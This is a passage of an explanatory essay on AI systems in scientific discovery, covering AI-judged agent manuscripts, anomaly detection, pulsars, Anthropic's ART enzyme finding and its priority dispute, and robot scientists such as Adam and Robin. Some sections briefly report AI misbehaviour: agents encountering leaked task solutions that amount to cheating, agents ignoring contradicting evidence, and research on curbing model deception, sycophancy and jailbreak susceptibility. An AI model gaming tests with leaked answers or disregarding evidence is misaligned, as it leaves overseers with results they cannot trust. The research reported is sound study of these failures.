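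Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' manuscripts with recent human preprints, with the authorship hidden. They scored the agents' manuscripts higher for experimental rigour (9.02 out of ten against 7.00) and for how well the evidence supported the conclusions (9.32 against 7.23). The human preprints scored higher for novelty (7.45 against 7.05) and significance (7.34 against 7.04).

Bao and colleagues' results are a reason to distrust all of these scores. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) adds that reviews by language models focus on technical soundness and discuss novelty less than expert reviews do, so the judges may have rewarded the agents' technical soundness and largely missed their lack of novelty. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents introduced far fewer new concepts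 than people did, although their novelty scores were close. The agents tended to choose familiar subjects and make small changes to existing tests.

The high marks for rigour also call for some caution. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* reports that when important review comments led to rerunning the code and comparing the results with the data, the main conclusion reversed in 77 of 156 cases. This checking is a strength of the experiment, since few human reviewers run the code. But an AI judge that only reads a manuscript could easily give a high score to a wrong conclusion. The laboratories also self-reported how much people had helped, and nobody has fully verified their accounts.

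*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) used a different method and found a similar tendency towards safe subjects. It estimated the likely impact of each machine idea from how often scientists cite the existing papers closest to it. Machine ideas averaged 0.387, while human papers that built on the same starting points averaged 0.492. The gap appeared in 11 of 12 fields, and the exception was mathematics, where models have had their greatest successes. But the measure is weak, since its correlation with the real citations of human papers is only about 0.16. It would also give a low score to an idea far from anything popular, even if that idea later started a new field.

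### When machines can test their own ideas

Machines did better in research on AI safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues assigned agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct bad behaviour in other language models, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). The agents designed extra training for a model, measured its effect on a public benchmark, and then tried to improve on it, while preserving most of the model's general ability.

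The agents worked on ten failures, and their methods significantly reduced all of them. The improvement carried over to a benchmark they hadn't used, to longer simulated conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large as the one they had practised on.

This is more encouraging than Si's results, but the agents could try an idea, see a score and use it to choose the next one, while Si's model had to choose ideas without trying any of them. The agents' success therefore doesn't show how good their first ideas were. Si's group suggested using experimental results to revise ideas.

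Chen and colleagues are careful about how far their result extends. They chose failures that researchers already understand well enough to benchmark. They contrast these with harder problems, such as supervising a model whose work people can't evaluate. On such problems, the agents would have no reliable score to improve. A benchmark gives the agents some of what the rules of chess gave AlphaZero, but somebody had to decide that deception was worth measuring and work out how to measure it.

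### Novel, true and useful

Scientists want a hypothesis to be new, true and useful, but these qualities are largely independent. The hypothesis that cf-PICIs travel between species inside migrating birds may well be new, but it is probably false as an account of how their DNA gets into cells. The claim that phages have tails is true but not new. An exact count of the cf-PICIs in one flask on a given day would be new and true but useless.

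More novel claims also tend to be less likely to be true. A specific claim is never more probable than a vaguer claim it implies. For example, "cf-PICIs use tails from several phages" can't be more likely than "cf-PICIs use tails". Claims that depart from current beliefs are also often false, because many of those beliefs rest on evidence. In Bao and colleagues' ratings, similarity to a scientist's own idea raised the rated probability by almost exactly as much as it lowered the rated novelty.

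How useful a hypothesis is depends on what would follow if it were true. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year. Ten cautious ones, each with a 60 percent chance of being true and worth one unit if so, are worth six units on average. Ten bold ones, each with a 5 percent chance of being true and worth 30 units if so, are worth 15 on average, but the laboratory that tests them has about a 60 percent chance of ending the year with nothing. A scientist whose grant is up for renewal may sensibly prefer the cautious list, even though science as a whole would gain more from the bold one.

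The scientists in the Chicago study behaved as this would suggest. Each extra point for probability raised their willingness to adopt a hypothesis by 0.31 points, compared with only 0.12 for novelty. A machine trained on their preferences would therefore make cautious suggestions. Other evaluations measure different qualities. For *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), 110 group leaders at Germany's Max Planck institutes rated how interesting they found 4,451 machine ideas, which doesn't show whether the ideas were correct.

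Even a false hypothesis can be useful if testing it leads to further research. Some of Co-Scientist's lower-ranked suggestions about cf-PICIs were useful to the London group in this way before anyone knew whether they were true.

### Ten unrelated words

Some claims about machine creativity rest on a much simpler test, the Divergent Association Task. It asks people to name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program scores the first seven valid ones by their average distance in meaning:

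score = (100 / 21) · Σ (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ))

Here wᵢ is a list of numbers that represents word i, based on which other words appear near it in ordinary text. The sum runs over the 21 possible pairs. The cosine is close to 1 for related words, so "cat" and "dog" add little to the score, while "cat" and "parliament" add more.

In 2026 Karim Jerbi of the University of Montreal and his colleagues compared language models with 100,000 people on this test. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the participants averaged higher than any model. News reports described the result as AI overtaking most people in creativity.

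The test is quick and cheap, and people's scores correlate with their performance on some other creative tasks. This correlation may not hold for machines, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argued about IQ tests. A short program could find an almost perfect list by searching a table of word distances, without understanding the words.

The test also leaves out what makes a hypothesis hard to find, because a list of words can't be false and doesn't have to explain anything. A scientist who connects two distant subjects needs a reason to think they are connected, and often the subjects aren't distant. The cf-PICI hypothesis links viruses, tails and bacteria, which are closely related words and would get a low score, but it was valuable because it explained how a head with no tail could get into so many kinds of cell.

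## Noticing what does not fit: pulsars and an enzyme system

Penadés's group had already noticed something odd about cf-PICIs, that heads without tails somehow get into many species of bacteria, and built their question around it, so Co-Scientist didn't have to notice the anomaly itself. Someone who discovers an anomaly usually has no such question to start from and is often looking for something else.

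### A centimetre of chart paper

In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, now Jocelyn Bell Burnell, was a doctoral student at Cambridge, where she had helped to build a radio telescope of about 2,000 small aerials strung between posts over four and a half acres. Her supervisor, Antony Hewish, had designed it to find quasars, which are very distant, compact sources of radio waves. Their signals twinkle as they pass through the thin gas that streams from the Sun, much as starlight twinkles in the Earth's atmosphere.

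The telescope's pens drew about 30 metres of chart a day. Covering the sky once took four days and about 120 metres of paper, and Bell read all of it by eye. In an after-dinner speech published in 1977, she recalled that after six or eight weeks she noticed some "scruff" that looked like neither a twinkling source nor human interference. It took up only a centimetre or so of paper, but she remembered seeing it before on charts of the same patch of sky.

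The scruff's return to the same patch of sky was an important clue. A given star passes overhead about four minutes earlier each day, or two hours earlier each month, because the Earth moves around the Sun. Most human activity follows ordinary clock time, so a signal that returned with the same stars was unlikely to come from cars or machinery. The scruff also appeared at night, when the telescope pointed away from the Sun and sources should hardly have twinkled.

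The chart moved too slowly to show detail, so Bell went to the observatory each day to record the source on faster-moving paper. For weeks she got only noise, because the source had faded. Then she skipped a day to attend a lecture, and the scruff appeared on that day's ordinary chart. On 28 November she recorded it on the faster paper and saw pulses one and a third seconds apart.

Hewish first thought the pulses must be artificial, since nobody knew of a star that could vary so quickly. The group considered radar echoes from the Moon, satellites in unusual orbits and a large metal building beside the telescope, and ruled them all out. Two colleagues picked up the pulses with another telescope and receiver, so the equipment wasn't causing them. Another colleague measured how much later each pulse arrived at lower frequencies, a delay caused by electrons in space. The length of the delay showed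 that the source was far outside the solar system but inside our galaxy.

They also considered whether aliens were sending the pulses. A transmitter on a planet would move towards us and away again as the planet circled its star, so the gaps between pulses would shrink and stretch. Hewish's timings showed only the Earth's motion. Just before Christmas, Bell found scruff in a different part of the sky, and it pulsed every 1.2 seconds. It seemed very unlikely that two civilisations were signalling to the Earth in the same way at the same time.

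Astronomers soon concluded that these sources, now known as pulsars, are neutron stars. A neutron star is a collapsed star about 20 kilometres across, and a pulsar sweeps a beam of radio waves past the Earth each time it turns. Hewish shared the 1974 Nobel Prize in Physics for the discovery, and many astronomers considered it unfair that Bell did not.

### What noticing involves

Like the mechanic watching the rev counter, Bell had to know what to expect before anything could look odd to her. She learned what quasars and interference look like by reading charts for weeks.

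She also had to decide that the scruff was worth pursuing, since a telescope that size picks up more strange signals than anyone has time to investigate. The weeks of useless recordings would have been a good reason to stop. Most of the work came after that decision, because the group had to rule out every kind of error they could think of.

Many anomalies don't survive this last step. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos from the CERN laboratory, 730 kilometres away, were arriving about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The difference was six times the estimated uncertainty, so chance could hardly explain it. The physicists had noticed a real discrepancy, but its main cause was a badly connected fibre-optic cable in their equipment.

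### Red spades

People often fail to notice an anomaly in plain sight. The psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman demonstrated this with playing cards in *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949). They showed 28 students five cards each, one at a time. Some of the cards had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades. They flashed each card for ten milliseconds at first, then for gradually longer, up to a second, until the student named it correctly.

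On average, students recognised normal cards at 28 milliseconds and altered ones at 114. They recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but still failed to recognise about a tenth of the altered cards after a second. All but one student at some point described an altered card as a normal one, for example calling a red six of spades the six of hearts. About half reported a compromise, such as a purple six. One student became so confused that he was no longer sure what a spade looked like.

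The students became much faster once they had correctly identified an altered card or two, presumably because they now knew that such cards existed. An expectation can therefore also hide an anomaly, since it is easier to see something familiar than to notice that something is wrong.

Bell Burnell has told a story about an anomaly that an expert explained away. In the late 1950s, a member of the public looked through a University of Chicago telescope at a star in the Crab Nebula and said it was flashing. The astronomer on duty told her all stars twinkle. She replied that she was a pilot and knew what twinkling looked like. The star is now known to be a pulsar that flashes 30 times a second, too fast for most people to see.

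Looking for something specific can make it harder to notice what does not fit. In *A hypothesis is a liability* (2020), the biologists Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher gave students invented data on the body mass and daily steps of 1,786 people. When plotted, the points formed a picture of a gorilla. Some students had particular hypotheses to test, while others only had to say what they concluded from the data. The students without hypotheses were almost five times as likely to find the gorilla, though only 33 students took part.

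### Measuring how odd something is

The simplest way for a program to find anomalies is to give each observation an *outlier score*:

score = |x − μ| / σ

Here x is the observation, μ is the average of normal observations, and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually vary. Suppose a café sells 200 coffees on an average day, with a standard deviation of 20. A day with 300 sales scores 5. If sales followed a bell curve, a day at least that far from the average would come about once in 4,800 years.

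The owner may still learn nothing from it, because a marathon went past the door that day. A single day with 188 sales scores only 0.6 and wouldn't attract attention. But if sales average 188 over the next 25 days, the whole period scores 3, because the average of 25 days varies much less than a single day, by 20/√25, or 4 coffees. Perhaps another café has opened round the corner. The most important anomaly in the owner's records may therefore be a run of days that each look ordinary, much as Bell's scruff became interesting only when it came back.

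Both calculations need a model of what is normal. If Sundays are always quiet, 200 coffees on a Sunday might be very odd, and a program that lumps all days together would miss it. A neural network can learn a much more detailed model, but only of what somebody records, so no analysis of sales figures would reveal that a customer had started to pay in forged notes.

Rare values also turn up often in a large enough collection. In a billion records, a value with a one-in-a-million chance will appear about a thousand times. A program that reported every such case would overwhelm its users with coincidences.

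*Bayesian surprise* comes closer to measuring importance. The computer scientists Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi proposed it as a measure of how far an observation changes what someone believes:

S = Σ P(h|D) · log₂ [P(h|D) / P(h)]

P(h) is the probability of hypothesis h before the data D, P(h|D) is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. For example, suppose you pick up a conjurer's coin and think there is a 99 percent chance that it is fair and a 1 percent chance that it has two heads. You toss it ten times and get ten heads. A fair coin does this once in 1,024 attempts and a two-headed coin does it every time, so the probability that the coin has two heads becomes

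0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/1,024) ≈ 0.91

and the surprise is

0.91 · log₂(0.91/0.01) + 0.09 · log₂(0.09/0.99) ≈ 5.6 bits.

Suppose you had got heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, heads, heads, heads, tails, tails instead. A fair coin produces this exact sequence just as rarely, once in 1,024 attempts. But the first tail proves that the coin isn't two-headed, which you were already almost sure of, so the surprise is only about 0.01 bits.

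Itti and Baldi give the example of snow on an untuned television. Each frame is a pattern nobody has seen before, yet viewers soon get bored because no frame changes what they believe. When Itti and Baldi recorded where people looked while watching videos, 72 percent of eye movements went to places that were more surprising than average.

Bayesian surprise can miss evidence for a hypothesis you haven't considered, which matters a great deal for discovery. If it had never occurred to you that a coin could have two heads, you would be certain it was fair before and after the tosses, and the formula would give zero however many heads you got. Bruner and Postman's students were in a similar position at first, since they weren't considering red spades. An outlier score doesn't have this problem. Ten heads in ten tosses is 3.2 standard deviations above the average of five, which is enough to alert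 even someone who has never heard of trick coins. Bell had no hypothesis about neutron stars, but she could still see that the scruff didn't belong.

Averaging the surprise over an experiment's possible results gives its expected information gain, which helps a scientist choose what to measure.

### Programs that look for surprises

AutoSciDACT, which Samuel Bright-Thonney and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of the same name, looks for unexpected groups of observations. It trains a neural network on known kinds of data, often from simulations, to reduce each observation to a few numbers. The training moves observations of the same kind closer together and different kinds further apart. A second program then tries to distinguish the new data from a reference set that contains only normal observations. If it can do this better than it can distinguish two normal sets, the new data probably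 contain something else. The method then calculates the probability that chance alone would produce such a difference. Scientists need this probability before they can claim a discovery.

The researchers tested the method by mixing small numbers of anomalous examples into images, artificial data, and data from astronomy, physics and biology. The method detected them in every field. Because it compares whole sets, it can find a slight excess of some kind of event even if no single event looks strange, as in the café's slow month.

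However, the researchers knew what they had hidden. An unknown phenomenon might differ from known ones in exactly the feature the network has learned to discard. Bell's ordinary charts had a similar defect, because they ran so slowly that the pulses blurred together. She had to speed up the recording to see them.

*Open-ended Scientific Discovery via Bayesian Surprise* (Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoDiscovery, a system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle that uses Bayesian surprise to decide what to investigate. The system receives a dataset but no question. A language model proposes a hypothesis, and the system asks the model repeatedly whether the hypothesis is true. The share of positive answers is the model's initial belief. Agents then write and run code to test the hypothesis on the data, and the system asks again with the results included. A tree search,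 like the one AlphaGo used to choose moves, spends more time on lines of investigation that have led to large changes in belief.

On 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, the method found 5 to 29 percent more surprising results than its competitors on the same budget. This is a weak test, because the language model rated how surprising the results were and the system was built to find results it would rate highly. Human experts also found about two-thirds of the results surprising, which is better evidence.

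But a surprising result is more likely to be a mistake. Statisticians call this Twyman's law, after the British audience researcher Tony Twyman: any figure that looks interesting is usually wrong. A program that searches for surprising results may make discoveries, but it will also find bugs in its own code and errors in the data, just as the OPERA team found a loose cable. The agents that published their own journal on alphaXiv had this problem, since many of their conclusions reversed when somebody reran the code.

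### Agents that ignore what they find

A language-model agent can come across something unexpected while doing another task, as Bell did. Several recent tests suggest that agents often continue with the task anyway.

In a small 2025 experiment, *Your AI Can't See Gorillas*, the blogger Chiraag Gohel gave Yanai and Lercher's data to two language models. The models plotted the points and discussed the trends without noticing the gorilla.

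*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) is a larger test, in which researchers left complete solutions to programming tasks where agents were likely to come across them. On one set of tasks, agents found the solution in about 80 percent of runs but used it in no more than half of the cases. On another, in over 90 percent of attempts they read that a command would return the full solution, but they used the command less than 7 percent of the time. Some agents may have held back because their training discourages cheating, so the numbers probably exaggerate how much they overlooked.

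*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), by Martiño Ríos-García and colleagues, examined more than 25,000 runs by research agents in eight fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of runs and changed a conclusion because a result contradicted it in only 26 percent. The choice of language model mattered far more than the surrounding software, which suggests that better instructions alone won't fix the problem.

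An agent that behaves like this could run a thousand experiments a day and still miss the most important result. Yanai and Lercher's students with hypotheses to test behaved similarly, and the cause may be similar too, since developers usually reward agents for finishing the assigned task. These results describe how often agents ignore evidence, but they don't show whether agents can ever notice something that people have missed.

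### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

Biologists find many new molecular systems by searching DNA databases. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out that the usual software looks for relatives of known systems and sorts them by features chosen in advance, so it misses oddities that fall outside those features. A human expert can notice such oddities but can't read billions of records.

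The six researchers, all at Anthropic, wanted to find out whether agents could do the expert's part. They chose reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, whereas cells normally copy DNA into RNA. Bacteria often use these enzymes to defend themselves against viruses, and laboratories use them as tools.

The agents ran on the model Claude Mythos 5. Constantin reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) that they worked for 21.5 hours without human input. They ran in 949 sessions, which other news reports round to 950 agents. For each task, one agent planned and did the work while a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases from a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. They scored 3,564 gene families that might work alongside these enzymes and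 filed 19 reports for people to read.

The instructions were to look for unknown partner genes next to the enzymes and didn't mention repeated DNA, according to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*. A supervising agent sent another agent to examine the DNA just in front of an unusual group of reverse transcriptase genes. The second agent read this DNA directly as a long string of the letters A, C, G and T, and called the region "spectacular" because it could see an array of repeats "by eye". It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps, compared the pattern with known systems and searched the literature before writing its report.

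Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs mainly in phages and consists of the enzyme's gene, a neighbouring gene for a protein of unknown function, and the array, in which a short motif recurs 3 to 21 times. The array resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool. A CRISPR array stores short sequences that guide an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA. But according to SMARTmania, the gaps between repeats are about 30 letters long in CRISPR and 120 to 220 in ART. ART also lacks the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins.

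Spotting repeats isn't difficult, since ordinary software has done it for decades. The agent's contribution was to look at this region without being told to search for repeats, and to judge them worth following up. Yoon and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity and traced its reaction back to signals that respond to repeated DNA. This suggests that the agent was responding to the sequence it was reading, although the finding doesn't show why another agent had sent it to that region.

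### What the laboratory confirmed

Human scientists did the follow-up work. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, they began with data published in 2022 by other researchers, who weren't studying ART but had recorded the RNA produced while a phage called SA1 infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria. In those data, the array produced many separate short RNAs, which made up as much as 8 percent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Anthropic's team then put the array into *E. coli*, without the virus, and found short RNAs again.

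The experiments confirm that cells copy the array into RNA. According to Constantin, the team hadn't shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does for the phage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that the finding was "preliminary" but might be a new gene-editing mechanism, Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called it "genuinely intriguing" in remarks Anthropic released.

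Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) mentions that the discovery of CRISPR also began when somebody noticed an unusual repeat. A Japanese group described the repeats in *E. coli* in 1987 and wrote that their biological significance was unknown. Experiments showed twenty years later that the repeats are part of an immune system. Many people had seen them by then, but explaining them took a hypothesis and a series of well-chosen experiments.

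Some biologists therefore thought the announcement overstated the importance of noticing something odd. One of them wrote in a widely shared post that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part, according to MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*. With pulsars, noticing was part of the difficulty. Theorists proposed neutron stars in the 1930s, but no one recognised a signal from one for more than thirty years.

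### Who saw it first

The enzyme was already known. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper that described a reverse transcriptase in a giant phage named MarsHill, along with a stretch of DNA beside it that doesn't code for protein. Anthropic acknowledged from the start that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the array and the partner protein.

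Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this, saying he and his colleagues had been studying these enzymes for four years. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which relays a New York Times report, gives his timeline. He first found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic later analysed. His group had not published any of this, but Mestre had worked with Claude for three years and uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of manuscripts about the enzymes. He worried that Anthropic had used them to train later models, and said he was switching to other companies' systems.

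Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

In October Mestre told CNN that the two findings were "essentially the same", but that he wasn't accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and couldn't prove that it had. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that he thought either information about his work had somehow reached the model in training, or people had given the search much more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He considered the second explanation more plausible. Anthropic didn't respond to CNN's request for comment. It posted its paper on the preprint server bioRxiv on 11 October, and five days later Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern;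 who found it first?* (2026) noted that outsiders couldn't yet compare the two findings because Mestre's work was still unpublished.

A third possibility is that both found the pattern independently. This happens often in science, and Amodei said a team at Stanford had separately described a comparable but distinct system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

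What the agents achieved depends on which of the three explanations is right. If Mestre's drafts were in the training text, the agent might have recognised the array partly because it had read about it, like Boden's twelve-year-old when an adult gives her the parts of a comparison. If the discoveries were independent, the agent's find was psychologically creative in Boden's sense, though Mestre may still have been the first person to make it.

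Some evidence supports Mestre's preferred explanation. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that its lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR editing. People with that background chose a family of enzymes that had already produced useful surprises and told the agents to look at the neighbouring genes. That choice excluded almost all of the database before the search began. But unless they gave more guidance than Anthropic has disclosed, they didn't tell the agents to look for repeats.

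On any of these accounts, a person could have seen the pattern, and Mestre says he did. The case is therefore stronger evidence that machines can look in more places, and weaker evidence that they can see things people can't. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for the analysis its agents did in a day. Finkelstein said the agents excel at a "needle in a haystack search" and can quickly work through a great many dead ends.

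It is still unclear how good the agents are at choosing among those leads. ART was one of 19 reports, and people chose it for laboratory work and an announcement. If most of the other 18 also describe something real and new, the agents have good judgement about what is worth pursuing. If most describe coincidences or known systems, a scientist still had to find the interesting one, though among 19 instead of 200,000.

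## Robot scientists deciding what data to collect

The agents that found ART searched an existing database. A scientist who needs new data has to decide what to measure before seeing any of it, and a bad choice can waste months. More than twenty years ago, researchers automated this decision for a narrow problem in yeast genetics.

### Choosing tests by information and price

Yeast makes its own amino acids in a series of steps. One enzyme turns substance A into B, another turns B into C, and so on until the amino acid is made. A strain that lacks the gene for the second enzyme can't grow on a plain medium. Adding C lets it grow, but adding B doesn't. Biologists can therefore find out which step a gene controls by deleting it and feeding the yeast different substances.

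King, Whelan and colleagues (2004), in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, described a robot that chose and ran experiments in repeated cycles. Its program contained a logical model of the genes, enzymes and substances involved in making one group of amino acids. Given a strain with a deleted gene, the program generated hypotheses about which enzyme the gene might encode and worked out what each one predicted. It then chose a feeding test for the robot to run and discarded every hypothesis that the result contradicted.

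The aim was to identify all the genes at the lowest total cost, as *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* explains. For each possible test, the program estimated the total roughly as

C + c · [p · J₁ + (1 − p) · J₀]

Here C is the price of the test, c is the average price of the others, and p is the probability that the yeast grows. J₁ and J₀ are the bits of uncertainty left if it grows and if it doesn't, respectively. A yes-or-no test removes at most one bit on average, so the number of bits left is a rough guide to how many more tests someone will have to pay for.

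For example, suppose a gene could encode any of 64 enzymes, all equally likely. A £1 test checks a single enzyme, and a £2 test rules out half of those that remain. Always choosing the cheaper test would cost about £32 on average, while six £2 tests would find the answer for £12. The £1 tests become the better choice near the end. With four enzymes left, checking them one at a time costs £2.25 on average, while halving them twice costs £4.

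In the yeast experiments, King and colleagues' strategy for choosing tests cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest test and a hundredth as much as choosing at random, and it was competitive with people. However, biologists already knew the answers, and the list of possible answers came from the designers' model. The strategy also looks only one step ahead, so roughly matching it doesn't show that people choose tests as well as any mind could.

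### Adam

The same group's next robot, Adam, started work at the end of 2005. (Some later accounts call both machines Adam.) Adam could start about 1,000 new experiments a day, according to *Representation of research hypotheses*, and people only had to maintain the equipment and refill its supplies. *The automation of science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) reported that Adam had formed and tested new hypotheses about what yeast genes do.

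Adam concentrated on "orphan" enzymes, which biologists believe yeast has, although they don't know which genes encode them. According to the paper's *Supporting Online Material*, Adam searched a model of yeast metabolism for orphan enzymes that yeast needs to grow normally. It then looked up genes for the same type of enzyme in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for the genes most similar to those. Each match became a hypothesis that the yeast gene encodes the orphan enzyme.

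One enzyme that Adam studied helps yeast make the amino acid lysine. Biologists had worked on it since the 1950s without settling which genes encode it. Adam's database had only one gene for it, from a rat, and three yeast genes resembled that one. To test each of the three, the program picked substances the robot had in stock that were close to the enzyme's reaction in the model. The robot then grew normal yeast and yeast without the gene, each with and without the added substance, in 24 wells for each combination.

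The results agreed with all three hypotheses. People then checked them by hand, partly by deleting two of the genes at a time. One double deletion killed the yeast, as expected if each gene could perform the other's function.

Decades of research probably missed what these genes do because other genes can back them up. Fourteen of the 20 genes in the study have close relatives elsewhere in the yeast genome, so deleting one may change growth only slightly. Detecting a difference that small takes more repetition than people could practically manage by hand. Adam's advantage was therefore mostly its ability to repeat experiments many times, since its rule for choosing substances was simple and biologists already used its method of forming hypotheses.

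*Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* places Adam and its successor, Eve, about a decade before the recent systems based on language models. Eve, which its makers described in 2015, searched for drugs. It used the results so far to predict which compounds were worth testing, instead of testing them all, and identified an anticancer compound that might work against malaria.

### How much an experiment can be expected to tell

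The 2004 program combined information with price. The statistician Dennis Lindley had proposed a measure of the information alone in 1956. An experiment's *expected information gain* is the average amount by which its result should reduce uncertainty about the hypotheses:

EIG = H(h) − Σ p(y) · H(h|y)

H(h) is the uncertainty before the experiment, p(y) is the probability of result y, and H(h|y) is the uncertainty that would remain after it.

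Suppose a biologist thinks two hypotheses are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. Under the first, her yeast has a 90 percent chance of growing, and under the second, a 10 percent chance. Whatever happens, she will end up 90 percent sure of one of them. The uncertainty left is

−0.9 · log₂(0.9) − 0.1 · log₂(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

so the experiment has an expected gain of 0.53 bits. If the chances of growth were 60 and 40 percent instead, she would end up only 60 percent sure. About 0.97 bits would remain, and the expected gain would be 0.03 bits.

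She would have to run the second experiment at least 19 times to expect to learn as much as she would from one run of the first. A laboratory that chose experiments like the second would learn more slowly than one that chose experiments like the first, even if it worked ten times as fast.

An experiment's expected information gain is zero if both hypotheses predict the same thing. Suppose each gives the yeast a 90 percent chance of growing in another medium. The result can't favour either hypothesis, so a program that maximises expected information gain will never choose this experiment. But if ten separate cultures all failed to grow, a scientist should conclude that both hypotheses were wrong or that something was wrong with the experiment, because the chance of ten failures under either hypothesis is one in ten billion.

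She could allow for this by adding a third hypothesis, "something else". If she gives it a probability of 10 percent and assumes that growth would then have a 50 percent chance, the experiment that scored zero now scores about 0.06 bits, more than the experiment with the 60 and 40 percent chances. But the 10 and 50 percent are both guesses, because she doesn't know what the something else would be.

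Adam's one likely mistake was its prediction that a gene called *BCY1* encodes an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. The program chose 11 substances that should affect a strain without that enzyme, and all 11 affected the strain without the gene. But other researchers had good evidence that the gene's protein helps control other enzymes, which may be enough to explain the results. Adam's model of metabolism contained no control mechanisms, so the program couldn't represent this explanation or choose a test to rule it out.

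### Robin and macular degeneration

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, works on a much less restricted problem. It uses language models to propose drugs for a disease and decide how to test them. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) announced its first result, which concerned dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness with few treatments. *Nature* published the full paper in May 2026.

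In *Put the Lab in the Loop*, one of Robin's agents searched the medical literature, and Robin used the agent's summaries to list ten mechanisms that might contribute to the disease. It drafted an experiment for each, and a language model ranked the drafts by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked draft proposed helping cells that support the retina take up and break down debris, a process called phagocytosis. Robin then listed 30 drugs that might help the cells do this and ranked them in a similar way.

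The researchers tested ten drugs on cells from this layer of the eye. Robin's data-analysis agent reported that one of them, Y-27632, had nearly doubled phagocytosis. Robin then proposed sequencing the treated cells' RNA to measure how active their genes were. *ABCA1*, a gene whose protein moves fats out of cells, was about three times as active. Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, calls this another clue for the researchers rather than proof of how the drug works.

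RNA sequencing was a sensible choice partly because it covers so many genes that it can reveal changes outside the current hypotheses. This makes it less prone to the problem that misled Adam. But it is also a routine next step in cell biology, so choosing it is weak evidence of unusual judgement.

In a second round, Robin suggested ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. It increased phagocytosis 1.89-fold according to Robin's analysis and 1.75-fold according to a human analysis. Robin also proposed KL001, an experimental drug that acts on the daily rhythm of cells.

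Robin chose phagocytosis, the candidate drugs and the follow-up experiment, but FutureHouse's claim that the intellectual framework was "entirely AI-driven" is a little strong. People picked the disease, reviewed the list of drugs, ran every experiment, told the analysis agent what type of analysis to do, and decided when to stop. According to Tran in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, they also wrote the manuscript.

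The idea's originality is also in dispute. Y-27632 and ripasudil both block enzymes called ROCKs, and a 2017 paper had already discussed ROCK inhibitors for diseases of the retina. FutureHouse says that, as far as it knows, nobody had proposed them for dry macular degeneration. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told Tran that anyone in the field would have known this was a meaningful hypothesis. FutureHouse conceded that the discovery was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to AlphaGo's famous move.

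### Nine hundred hours in two

According to the *Nature* paper, Robin reduces the "cognitive labour" of a discovery cycle from between 872 and 937 human hours to less than two, Clinical Laboratory International reports in *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026). That would make reading, planning and analysis more than 400 times faster, but Robin did not shorten the time needed to grow the cells.

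The human figure is an estimate, and reading presumably accounts for more than half of it. Robin read 551 papers in about 30 minutes. ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) puts the same work at 540 hours by hand, or nearly an hour per paper. An expert who knew the field would skip many of those papers and skim others, so the real saving is probably smaller.

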